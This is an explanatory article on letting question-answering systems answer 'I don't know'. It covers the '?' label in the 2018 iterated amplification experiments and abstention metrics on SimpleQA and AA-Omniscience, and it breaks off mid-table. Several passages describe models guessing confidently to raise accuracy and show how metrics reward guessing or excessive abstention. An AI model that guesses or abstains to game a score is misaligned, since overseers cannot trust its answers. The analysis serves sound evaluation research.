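# "I don't know" as an answer option in supervised question answering, and its effect on measured accuracy

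## What does it mean to let a learner answer "I don't know"?

Supervised question answering uses examples to train a system to answer questions. Each example pairs a question with a label, the answer the system should give, and training adjusts the system until its answers match the labels. The system being trained is called the learner, and the source of the labels is called the overseer. The overseer may be a person, a program, another model or a mixture. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the overseer combined a program that broke hard questions into smaller ones, a model that imitated the program, and copies of the learner, which answered the smaller questions.

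Training moves the learner's answers towards the overseer's labels, which are usually but not always correct. When the overseer is wrong, a learner that perfectly matches the labels repeats the mistake.

Letting a learner answer "I don't know" means that the designer makes it one of the official answers, decides when it is the right one, and decides what it scores. A language model can produce the words at any time, but that alone does little. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to give the date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though the birthday is in autumn. They blame training and evaluation that reward a guess over an admission of ignorance.

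### The enlarged answer set

To let a learner answer "I don't know", the designer adds a new symbol, ?, to the set Y of ordinary answers. The learner then chooses from Y ∪ {?}, and choosing ? is called abstention. Some authors write the symbol as IDK, ⊥ or ∅ instead.

The question "In which season does Anna Weber's birthday fall?", about an invented resident of a small town, has four possible answers in Y: spring, summer, autumn and winter. If the learner gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.15 and must choose one, it answers "autumn". If those probabilities are accurate, it will be wrong on 60% of questions like this one. A fifth option, "?", lets it answer "I don't know" instead.

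There are two quite different ways to make the "?" come out. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, define the system as a pair, a predictor h that picks an ordinary answer and a rejector r that decides whether to let the answer through. In their simplest example r(x) is the largest of the probabilities, and the output m(x) is

- "?" if r(x) < t,
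- h(x) otherwise,

for some cut-off t. With t = 0.5, Anna Weber's season comes out as "?", while a neighbour for whom the learner puts 0.85 on winter gets "winter". The overseer never has to write a "?" for this to work.

Alternatively, the overseer writes "?" (a don't-know label) as the target for some training examples, and the learner predicts it as it would any other answer. Its probabilities now cover five options, say 0.08, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.07 for the seasons and 0.60 for "?". The 0.60 is the learner's estimate of the chance that the overseer wrote "?" here, not a degree of doubt about the season. A learner that put 0.99 on "?" would have almost no doubt about what to output.

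### Three things the symbol can mean

"Autumn" is true or false of Anna Weber. "?" is neither, and whether it was the right output depends on what the designer wanted it to report. It might report that the question has no answer, that the overseer reached no conclusion, or that the learner is unsure. Suppose the overseer is a town clerk who labels questions from the archive. The same question can then arise in each of these situations:

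| Situation | Is there one right answer? | Clerk's label | Learner's best guess | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two women share the name, with birthdays in April and October | No | ? | None is justified | Asking which woman |
| One Anna Weber, birthday in October, but her papers disagree | Yes, autumn | ? | Autumn, at 0.90, from a newspaper notice the clerk never saw | Better records for the clerk |
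| One Anna Weber, and her papers agree | Yes, autumn | Autumn | Autumn, at 0.40 | More training data, or a look-up |

The case of the conflicting papers is awkward because the learner has reached an answer that the overseer has not. If the clerk grades against the archive, "autumn" counts as a mistake although it is true. If the designer wanted "?" to express the learner's own doubt, the clerk's label wrongly trains the learner to answer "?" when it knows the answer.

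Research on language models mostly concerns the other two situations. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests models on questions about images and other evidence, counts a question as unanswerable if it has no valid answer or if several answers are equally defensible, as with the two Anna Webers. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, list six kinds of question that call for abstention: those with no known answer, those with a false premise, stale ones, subjective ones, those that leave out needed context, and those that leave the asker's intention unclear. In their example of missing context, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. The stale questions fit oddly in this list because they have good answers that the learner lacks. They concern events after the model's training data ends, and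 a learner with newer data could answer them.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can tell a defective question from their own ignorance. Each of 18 models had to answer, or output "Data Uncertain" if the question lacked a unique answer, or "Model Uncertain" if the question was sound but beyond the model. Annotators can mark defective questions in advance, but the questions beyond a model differ from model to model, so Ren and colleagues took them to be the answerable questions that each model failed. They scored each kind of verdict by F1, which combines how many such cases a model catches with how often its verdict is right. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0% at spotting defective questions and 29.0% at spotting its own gaps; the small Qwen3-8B scored 69.8% and 4.0%. On mathematics, however, GPT-5 mini was better at recognising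 its own limits (89.5%) than defective problems (60.2%). These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the results are a good reason not to treat a bare "I don't know" as evidence of any particular cause.

The undecided overseer gets less attention. In the 2018 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the program returned "?" when the answers to its smaller questions were inconsistent or inconclusive. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a test of factual accuracy, also lets the overseer abstain. One model grades the responses of others as correct, incorrect, not attempted or unknown. "Not attempted" means that the model under test abstained, and "unknown" means that the grader did, whereas a single "?" could confuse the two.

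A designer can also use separate symbols for different reasons the learner doesn't know the answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the learner cannot recover the right relation between input and answer, from novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give each its own symbol. Their method, for problems with two possible labels, keeps every label that is plausible at a chosen error level. If it keeps neither label, it outputs the novelty symbol, and if it keeps both, it outputs the ambiguity symbol.

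### Refusals, "none of the above" and confidence numbers

Papers differ on whether abstention includes refusals on grounds of harm, such as declining to explain how to pick a lock, which a model may know how to do. Wen, Yao and colleagues' survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) includes them, since its framework lets a system abstain because of the query, the model's knowledge, or human values. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude refusals based on policy, safety or copyright. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals into "cannot" and "should not", and only a "cannot" is a candidate for the don't-know symbol. The distinction matters for scoring because a refusal on grounds of harm is no evidence about what the learner knows.

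Refusing out of ignorance and refusing to avoid harm are less distinct inside a language model than their definitions suggest. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set contains a question about something fictional or otherwise unsupported, a comparable request about a real and sensitive target, and a near-identical twin of each that the model should answer. They measured how the model's internal activations shift between a twin and its refused version. In six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the shifts for ignorance and harm pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar (1 would mean identical directions).

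The overlap was uneven. A classifier trained on activations to identify harm refusals also identified ignorance refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on ignorance refusals reached only 58 to 63% on harm refusals, where guessing would give 50%. When Son and colleagues taught the models to refuse harmful requests first and to admit ignorance second, general ability and correct answers fell substantially, while the reverse order preserved both. Don't-know labels may therefore interact with a model's existing safety training, at least in models of this size.

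Unlike "I don't know", "none of the above" is an ordinary answer. It asserts that every listed option is wrong, and that assertion can be false. It is always false for the Anna Weber question, however little anyone knows about her, because the four seasons cover the whole year. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows the option only where a question has a single exact answer, and makes it correct by removing that answer from the list. Choosing it then requires enough knowledge to reject every remaining option, which is hard for models. When Tam and colleagues replaced the right option in a standard multiple-choice test with "none of the above", DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. Adding the phrase as one more wrong option left scores near their usual level.

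Models also use the two phrases differently. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) studied questions with several correct options, using a procedure in which the model selects options until it picks one that means "stop". When that option was "I don't know", three small models tended to select too many options, more so than when it was "none of the above". This is weak evidence because the exact-match scores differed by only one to two points, but it is consistent with the birthday experiment.

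A confidence number adds a probability to the ordinary answer, as in "autumn, 40%". This carries more information than "?", because a cut-off can turn the number into "?", but the number can't be recovered from a "?", which looks the same whether the learner's best guess stood at 45% or at 26%. Somebody still has to choose the cut-off, and the usefulness of the method depends on how reliable the probabilities are. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that language models could give reliable probabilities for multiple-choice answers when the format suited them, but that the probabilities got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

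### Coverage, accuracy and calibration

Suppose a learner faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 15 wrongly, and says "I don't know" to the remaining 25.

Coverage is the share of questions that get a substantive answer, here 75%. Overall accuracy divides the correct answers by all the questions, which gives 60%, so an abstention counts like an error. Accuracy when answering divides the correct answers by the substantive answers alone, which gives 60/75, or 80%. Wen and colleagues call this reliable accuracy, *The FACTS Leaderboard* calls it attempted-accuracy, and *HalluLens* (2025) gives the SimpleQA test's term as "correct given attempted". Accuracy when answering means little without coverage, since a learner could reach 100% by answering one easy question and abstaining on the other 99.

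Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and results. If a learner is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it assigns a 70% probability are right. A learner can be well calibrated and still know very little. For example, a learner predicting the birth season of everyone in a town could give each season 25% and be well calibrated, provided birthdays were spread evenly over the year.

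### Where the idea comes from

The idea is much older than language models. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues trace it to C. K. Chow, whose 1957 and 1970 papers worked out when a classifier should reject an input instead of labelling it. Learning theorists took it up separately. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) had a learner produce a program that could output "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) let a learner output either a prediction or ⊥, meaning "I don't know", provided that it limited its use of ⊥. Reading-comprehension datasets brought the option into language research. SQuAD 2.0, from 2018, included questions that the passage does not answer. Natural Questions and PubMedQA followed in 2019, and PubMedQA allowed "maybe" as well as "yes" and "no". Also in 2018, Christiano and colleagues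 included a "?" in the vocabulary of an experiment on overseeing learners, in which the overseer relied on the learner's answers.

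## Why did an early oversight experiment add a "?" answer?

The overseer in that experiment relied on the learner by design. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks too big for any person to do or grade, such as designing a transit system, so nobody could write labels for them. But a person may be able to split such a task into parts and combine the results once the parts are done. In their method, iterated amplification, the learner does the parts while it is still being trained.

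The labels depend on the answers of a half-trained learner, which sometimes make no sense. When they don't, the overseer returns "?". This rule appears only in one sentence of an appendix, without an explanation, but the way the training loop works suggests a reason.

### The training loop

Given a question, the expert H poses a sub-question that would help, and a copy of the learner X answers it. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H combines the sub-answers into an answer to the original question. X then trains on that question and answer by ordinary supervised learning, so that it learns to give in one step an answer that previously needed H and several copies of X.

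At first X answers at random, and H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to answer those, and H can then use X's answers to handle slightly harder questions. X learns these in turn, and the range of questions it can answer grows. Training never uses an answer key for the hard questions.

X trains on labels from H′, a model that imitates H, so H had to handle only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task. A learner trained directly on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Because the labels come from H′, a "?" label is a prediction that H would have returned "?". If H′ fails to predict a "?", X gets a substantive label that H would not have given.

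With a short program as H, the experiments covered five toy problems:

- **Permutation powering:** find where an item ends up after the same shuffle has moved it k times.
- **Sequential assignments:** work out the value of a variable defined in terms of earlier variables.
- **Wildcard search:** add up a function's values over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*.
- **Shortest path:** count the steps from one point to another in a network of one-way links.
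- **Union find:** find the label attached to the group of connected points that contains a given point.

On all five, X came close to a learner trained on the true answers, though it needed somewhat more training steps and about twice the computation per question. So labels built from a learner's own answers can work, at least when a correct program does the splitting and combining.

### How a shortest-path question ends in "?"

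In all five tasks, Christiano and colleagues have H return "?" when X's answers are inconsistent or inconclusive. H can ask X sub-questions, and it can also ask a few "primitive" questions about the problem, which get an immediate, correct answer. In the shortest-path task, H can ask whether a link leads from one point to another, or ask for a random neighbour of a point.

To find the distance from x to y, H does the following:

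1. Check whether a link leads from x to y. If so, return 1.
2. Ask X for the first point on the path from x to y, and call the reply z.
3. Check whether a link leads from x to z. If not, return "?".
4. Ask X for the distance from z to y, and call the reply d.
5. Return d + 1.

Suppose a network has two routes from A to D, A→B→C→D and A→E→F→G→D, so the shortest distance is 3. H finds no direct link from A to D and asks X for the first point on the path. If X replies "B", H confirms the link from A to B, asks for the distance from B to D, gets 2 and returns 3. If X replies "C", H finds no link from A to C and returns "?". Without that check, H would ask for the distance from C to D, get the correct answer of 1, and return 2 instead of 3.

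The check catches only mistakes that a primitive question can expose, so H can still return a wrong label instead of "?". If X replies "E", H wrongly returns 4, because the link exists and the distance from E to D really is 3. If X replies "B" but then gives the distance from B to D as 5, H wrongly returns 6.

The listed steps don't cover the case where d is "?". The general rule implies that H then returns "?", since adding one to "?" doesn't give a distance.

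H handles the other kind of question in this task, which asks for the first point on the path, differently. It gets one candidate from X and a second either from X or by picking a random neighbour, then discards any candidate that x doesn't link to. If both remain, H keeps the one closer to the destination. (The appendix has H measure the distance to the first candidate instead, which looks like a mistake.) If neither remains, H returns a random neighbour rather than "?".

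The paper gives no reason for the difference, but a plausible one is that a random neighbour is at least a legal first step, which later comparisons can improve. For instance, once X has learned that D is 2 steps from B and 3 from E, H can replace "E" with "B". A made-up distance is false, and H would add one to it and pass it on.

### Why X has to be able to answer "?" too

Christiano and colleagues make "?" a label for X to learn, rather than keeping it as H's internal record that a question had gone badly. This matters because H uses X's answers to produce its next labels.

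At an early stage, X may have learned to recognise direct links and little else. H asks for the distance from A to D, and X correctly offers B as the first point. H then asks for the distance from B to D, which X hasn't learned yet. If H's earlier attempts at this sort of question ended in "?", X has probably learned to answer "?", and H then returns "?" for A to D as well. This gives X no useful answer to learn from, but it avoids teaching X a false one. Once X learns that B is 2 steps from D, H can return 3 for A to D.

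The "?" answer plays roughly the same role as infinity in textbook shortest-path algorithms, which start by setting every distance to infinity and replace it when they find a route. In the idealised version of the 2018 loop, the process reaches pairs at distance 1 first, then 2, then 3, and pairs it hasn't reached yet stay at "?".

Some pairs might keep the answer "?" permanently. If no path leads from x to y, then none leads to y from any neighbour of x. H's rule makes the distance from x one more than the distance from one of its neighbours, but a chain of neighbours in a finite network must eventually loop or reach a dead end. No set of ordinary numbers can therefore satisfy the rule for these pairs, whereas answering "?" for all of them does. With two random links per point, as in this task, rather more than a third of ordered pairs have no connecting path. The paper says only that it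 drew "valid" networks, without defining the word, so the experiment may have excluded such cases.

Without a separate "?" answer, the same symbol would have meant both "there is no such distance" and "H and X haven't worked it out yet". Only the second goes away with more training.

### The alternative of dropping inconclusive examples

A designer could avoid the "?" answer by discarding every question H can't answer and training X only on the rest. This looks cautious, since H never has to give an answer it doubts and nothing in the training data would teach X to give up.

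H will still ask X the discarded questions when they come up as parts of larger ones, and without "?" X must give an ordinary answer. In the early stage above, most of the distances that survive the filter are 1, because direct links are the only pairs H can settle alone. Asked for the distance from B to D, X may well answer 1. H then adds one and labels the distance from A to D as 2. The check on the first point doesn't catch this error, because B really is a neighbour of A. X then trains on the false label, and H can build on X's new mistake when working out the distance from a point one step before A.

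| | X's answer for B to D | H's label for A to D | What X learns about A to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive examples kept as "?" | "?" | "?" | No distance yet |
| Inconclusive examples dropped | A guess, say 1 | 2 | A wrong distance |

Dropping an example removes H's doubt from the data, but the question stays in the loop. It also leaves X with a skewed sample, since the remaining questions are mostly the easy ones.

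This argument is inferred from how the training works, and the damage could be modest. X might generalise well enough to guess correctly. The loop also keeps producing new labels and uses each one about ten times before removing it, so a correct 3 can replace a false 2 once X gets the distance from B to D right. But when a question needs several sub-answers, any wrong one could spoil the result. Measuring how much "?" helps would require a run without it, which Christiano and colleagues don't report.

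The protection also depends on X learning when to answer "?". If X gives numbers where H's labels had "?", the guesses return, and if it answers "?" too often, H has nothing to combine.

### The 85% gate

Training started with problems of size 8 and worked up to size 64. For shortest path, the size is the number of points in the network. The maximum size went up whenever X reached at least 85% accuracy at predicting the labels in its dataset. After each increase, half the problems had the new maximum size, and the rest had a range of sizes up to it.

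"Accuracy" here means agreement with the labels, which come from H′ and copies of X. If the label for A to D is wrongly 4 and X also predicts 4, the prediction counts as a success. The graphs of final performance instead use a held-out test set.

According to a footnote, the 85% excludes answers of "?", because they are easy to predict and don't show that X has mastered the task. Suppose 850 of 1,000 labels are "?" and the other 150 are real answers. If every label counted, a learner that always outputs "?" would score 85% and pass. This score is the always-abstain baseline. With the "?" labels excluded, the same learner gets 0 of 150.

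A loop of this kind can produce an 85% share of "?". If X always answered "?", H could settle only the distances between directly linked points. A network of size 8 has 16 links and 64 ordered pairs (H also accepts questions about the distance from a point back to itself), so about 75% of distance labels would be "?". At size 64 there are 128 links and 4,096 pairs, and the share would be about 97%. X's useless answers would lead H to produce labels that mostly matched them, and the match would improve as the problems got bigger. In the actual shortest-path task, the questions about first points would lower this learner's score, because H never answers those with "?", but the danger is still real enough to justify the footnote.

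The natural reading of the footnote is that it leaves out examples whose *label* is "?". The gate then treats the possible outcomes as follows, assuming for simplicity that the real labels are correct:

| Label | X gives the right answer | X gives a wrong answer | X answers "?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | Success | Failure | Failure |
| "?" | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

The bottom row contains three different kinds of behaviour. X may have worked out something that H could not, it may have agreed with H that the question was inconclusive, or it may have made up an answer. The gate doesn't distinguish between these cases. The "?" answer was supposed to prevent made-up answers, but a learner that makes up many answers can move on to harder problems as easily as one that makes up none.

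Training should still push X to answer "?" on the "?" examples rather than make answers up, because the footnote concerns only the decision to raise the size and doesn't remove them from training. That decision doesn't depend on whether the training has worked.

### The other reading of the footnote

"Answers of '?'" could also mean X's own answers. The gate would then ignore every question on which X *predicts* "?" and score the rest, which is accuracy when answering, with H's labels in place of the truth. The two readings reward different learners. Take the same 1,000 labels and compare four:

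- The **always-"?"** learner never gives a substantive answer.
- The **careful** learner gets 130 of the 150 real labels right and 12 wrong, and answers "?" to the other 8. It also answers "?" to all 850 questions labelled "?".
- The **reckless** learner does the same on the 150 but makes up an answer to each of the 850.
- The **timid** learner answers only 20 of the 150, gets 19 right, and answers "?" to everything else.

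| Learner | Everything counted | "?" labels left out | "?" predictions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "?" | 850/1,000 = 85% | 0/150 = 0% | 0/0, undefined |
| Careful | 980/1,000 = 98% | 130/150 = 87% | 130/142 = 92% |
| Reckless | 130/1,000 = 13% | 130/150 = 87% | 130/992 = 13% |
| Timid | 869/1,000 = 87% | 19/150 = 13% | 19/20 = 95% |

If accuracy excludes questions whose label is "?", a learner that answers "?" too often scores poorly, but one that guesses when it should answer "?" isn't penalized. Excluding questions where the learner predicts "?" penalizes that guessing, but gives the highest score to the learner that answers "?" too often. X could then raise its score by answering "?" whenever it might be wrong, and the problems would get larger even though X answered almost none of them.

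The stated reason for the exclusion fits the first reading better. A "?" that is "easy to correctly predict" sounds like a label, and a rule meant to test mastery shouldn't promote a learner that avoids nearly every question. The code could show which reading is correct, and Christiano has published it, according to the LessWrong post *usable implementation of ida available*.

Under the first reading, the designer could fill the gap by measuring how often X gives a substantive answer when the label is "?". This rate is 0% for the careful learner and 100% for the reckless one. A high rate wouldn't always be bad, since X may know something that H doesn't, but it would give the designer a reason to check those answers.

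How much this mattered in 2018 depends on how common "?" was, but Christiano and colleagues don't report the share of "?" labels for any task or stage of training. If it was 2%, counting those labels could have changed X's score by at most two percentage points. If it was near 85%, the gate tested something only because those labels were excluded. The main results compare the whole method with training on true answers, so they show that a system with "?" worked, but not whether "?" helped.

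### What later work did with the symbol

Accounts of the method soon left out the "?". OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the experiments, explains the loop and names the five tasks without mentioning it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a user who guesses the answer to a harder question by combining the answers to simpler ones, and a stronger system that trains on the guess as an approximation of the truth. This version doesn't cover the case where the user can't arrive at a guess.

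*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) describes the 2018 paper as the only one that had implemented the method. It too explains the shortest-path task without "?". Its version takes the minimum over all of a point's neighbours, so H never has to rely on X to name the right one.

Evans and colleagues also suggested using X's confidence to choose between two methods. X answers quickly, in one step, but may be wrong; splitting the question up is slower and usually more reliable. If X's confidence were well calibrated, the system could accept X's quick answer when confidence was high and split the question up when it was low. This seems better than abstaining immediately when more work can settle the question, though the system would still need something like "?" for cases where the slow method also fails. Evans and colleagues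 were proposing projects for others to take up and had not run the experiment.

When researchers moved from toy problems to ordinary language, people took over some of the checking. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise short sections of a novel and then to summarise the summaries. Human labellers wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, using its summaries of smaller parts instead of reading the whole book. The abstract doesn't mention a don't-know symbol. Labellers can rank two poor summaries, so they can often give useful feedback without endorsing either.

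In *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a developer split questions about scientific papers into steps for a language model. The developer compared the results with known correct answers, traced each failure to a particular step, and rewrote that step or split it further. On one task, describing the placebo used in a clinical trial, accuracy rose from 25% to 65%. H couldn't repair steps this way in 2018, because it followed a fixed program and had no answer key.

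*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) also uses the idea of abstaining when the parts don't fit together. It asks a language model the same question twice, once directly and once in smaller steps. If the two final answers differ in meaning, the system abstains; otherwise it gives the direct answer. For example, a model asked where a film's director was born might say "Denmark" directly, but "Sweden" after first naming the director and then looking for that person's birthplace. The system would then say "I don't know".

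This is close to H's rule of returning "?" on inconsistent results, but here the system abstains when answering a user, and the abstention doesn't become a training label. A mistaken abstention therefore affects only one answer, whereas in the 2018 loop the learner would have trained on it. Neither check can catch a mistake that is consistent with everything else the model says. If both routes lead to "Denmark", the system answers "Denmark", even if the director was born elsewhere.

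## What does accuracy measure once some answers are "I don't know"?

When a learner must answer every question, its share of right answers determines its share of wrong ones, so 70% right means 30% wrong. The "?" answer adds a third outcome, so two learners with the same share of right answers can give very different numbers of wrong ones. The choice of which "?" answers to leave out determined what the 85% gate in the 2018 experiments tested, and test scores for today's language models depend on similar choices.

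### Six measures from three counts

Let c, w and a be the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that the total number of questions is n = c + w + a. The usual measures combine these counts differently and can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave two small OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, all of which have an answer. Another model graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not answered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. The table shows six measures calculated from these shares, along with the always-abstain baseline.

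| Measure | Formula | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | c / n | 16.0% | 20.6% | 0% |
| Coverage | (c + w) / n | 36.8% | 97.4% | 0% |
| Accuracy when answering | c / (c + w) | 43.5% | 21.1% | Undefined |
| Error rate over all questions | w / n | 20.8% | 76.8% | 0% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − w) / n | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| "Hallucination rate" | w / (w + a) | 24.8% | 96.7% | 0% |

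The last formula comes from AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including "I don't know".

o4-mini's overall accuracy is 4.6 points higher, but GPT-5-mini is twice as accurate when it answers, and it also has the better error rate, net score and hallucination rate. Overall accuracy leaves out the 56 points of extra wrong answers that came with o4-mini's extra correct ones. An earlier comparison, which Kalai and colleagues published in September 2025 using figures from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, shows the same reversal. In it, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong.

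A baseline that answers "I don't know" to every question has a better error rate, net score and hallucination rate than either model. Its net score is higher only because both models gave more wrong answers than right ones. That would be a good reason not to use the models if a wrong answer did as much harm as a right answer did good, which depends on the application.

The shares of correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" add up to 100%, so any two determine the third. Overall accuracy and coverage are therefore enough to calculate all the other measures, but a test report that gives only one number is incomplete because no single measure determines the rest.

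### Scoring well without knowing more

Each measure can also be raised without any gain in knowledge. Suppose a learner faces 100 questions with four options each. It knows the answers to 20 and has no idea about the other 80, so a guess on one of those is right a quarter of the time. It could follow any of four policies:

| Policy | Right / wrong / abstained | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when answering | Net score | Hallucination rate |
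|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess whenever unsure | 40 / 60 / 0 | 40% | 40% | −20 | 100% |
| Answer only what it knows | 20 / 0 / 80 | 20% | 100% | +20 | 0% |
| Answer one easy question | 1 / 0 / 99 | 1% | 100% | +1 | 0% |
| Never answer | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0% | Undefined | 0 | 0% |

The learner has learned the same 20 things in every row. Guessing doubles its overall accuracy because a wrong guess scores no lower than an abstention. Coverage is even easier to raise, since any answer, right or wrong, counts towards it.

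Accuracy when answering has the opposite weakness, because a learner can score 100% by answering one easy question and saying "I don't know" to the rest. A learner that reports everything it knows and abstains otherwise gets the same score. The two learners also have the same hallucination rate and error rate, and both rates are perfect for a learner that never answers.

The net score works best here because it ranks the most useful policy first and the guesser last. However, it always counts one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer. A learner that answers every question and is right 45% of the time therefore scores −10, below a learner that never answers. That ranking suits a pharmacist, whose errors can harm people, better than a quiz team. The next section covers how the penalty for an error affects a learner's decision to guess.

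### Making both models answer

A low overall accuracy can mean that a model knows little or that it abstains a lot. One way to separate the two is to stop the model from abstaining. Kalai and colleagues repeated the SimpleQA test with instructions never to abstain, and both models almost always complied:

| | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, free to abstain | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
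| GPT-5-mini, told to answer | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, free to abstain | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to answer | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini now leads in overall accuracy, by 21.8% to 20.2%. The gap is small, about 70 questions out of 4,326, but Kalai and colleagues found it statistically significant (P < 0.01). The older model's original lead therefore came from guessing more often.

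The rerun also gives a rough idea of whether GPT-5-mini had abstained on the right questions. Its coverage rose by 61.7 points, of which 5.8 were correct answers and 55.9 were wrong ones. About 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43.5% of its original answers. So most of its abstentions were on questions it would have got wrong, and abstaining on the others lowered its overall accuracy by about 6 points. The estimate is rough because a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt.

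Even so, GPT-5-mini was wrong on more than half the questions it answered. It was still not good at withholding wrong answers, though it was much better than o4-mini.

### Comparing learners at equal coverage

Forcing every answer compares the two models at nearly equal coverage, 98.5% and 99.6%. Someone who plans to use a learner only for its surest answers needs a comparison at lower coverage, and the ranking may be different there. A risk-coverage curve shows the whole range. Risk here means the share of substantive answers that are wrong, or 100% minus accuracy when answering. To draw the curve:

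1. Have the learner answer every question and attach a confidence to each answer.
2. Sort the answers from most to least confident.
3. Keep the most confident 10%, say, treat the rest as abstentions, and compute the risk of the answers kept.
4. Repeat for 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, and plot risk against coverage.

Two learners each answer ten questions. Ordered from most to least confident, the first learner's answers are right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong, right. The second learner's are right, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, wrong, wrong. The first learner gets six right and the second gets five, but the second learner's mistakes are mostly among its least confident answers.

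| Coverage | Risk of the first learner | Risk of the second learner |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1/4 = 25% | 0/4 = 0% |
| 60% | 2/6 = 33% | 1/6 = 17% |
| 80% | 3/8 = 38% | 3/8 = 38% |
| 100% | 4/10 = 40% | 5/10 = 50% |

The curves meet at 80% coverage and are still equal at 90%. The second learner has lower risk between 20% and 70%, but the first has lower risk at 100%. Researchers sometimes rank learners by the area under each curve, but this single number hides the crossing, which a designer needs to know about. For example, if the system must answer every question, its risk at 40% coverage doesn't matter.

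Only the order of the confidences affects the curve. Halving all of a learner's confidences would leave the curve unchanged but make calibration much worse. Kalai and colleagues use two extreme cases to show why calibration error is a poor measure of false answers. A model that always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error if it is always wrong, and the largest possible calibration error if it is always right. Its risk, by contrast, would be 100% at every coverage in the first case and 0% in the second.

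A model that only writes "I don't know" in some of its replies provides one point on the curve, because there is no confidence to sort by. In the free run, GPT-5-mini's point was at 36.8% coverage and 56.5% risk. The published counts don't determine o4-mini's risk at that coverage. If o4-mini had dropped answers until 36.8% were left, about 21% of the remainder would have been right if it dropped them at random, and 56% if it kept every right answer. GPT-5-mini got 43.5% of its answers right, which is between the two, so we can't tell from these counts which model is better at that coverage. Finding out would require collecting confidences from o4-mini or getting it to abstain more often.

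### Net score and hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience

Some newer tests make abstention part of the main result. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The test's first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, ranging from law and medicine to software. The models had no search tools and were told to answer only when confident, because abstaining was better than being wrong. The main result was the net score.

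Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, so a system that scored zero by abstaining on every question would have come fourth. They acknowledge this as a limitation but say such abstention is rare in practice, because even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest overall accuracy, 39% each. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. The two rates add up to more than 100% for each model because accuracy is a share of all questions, while the hallucination rate is a share of only those the model didn't answer correctly. Grok 4 failed to answer 61% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 64% of those, or about 39% of all questions, so its net score was around zero. The same calculation gives GPT-5 an error rate of about 49% and a net score of about −10. Claude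 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, despite a lower overall accuracy of 36%.

Since then, small models have come much closer to the always-abstain baseline. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in May that MiniCPM5-1B scored −1, the best result for its size, by declining to answer most questions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that a larger model from the same series, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% of all questions right and scored −12. Qwen3.5 9B got 16% right but scored −53, so it got about 69% wrong. MiniCPM5-2B therefore has the higher net score with half as many correct answers. That ranking seems reasonable for someone who would believe every answer, but not for someone who could easily check each one.

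Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026, with 3,000 questions. It had removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before and the two versions' figures aren't comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leaders are:

| Measure | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 67 | Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort |
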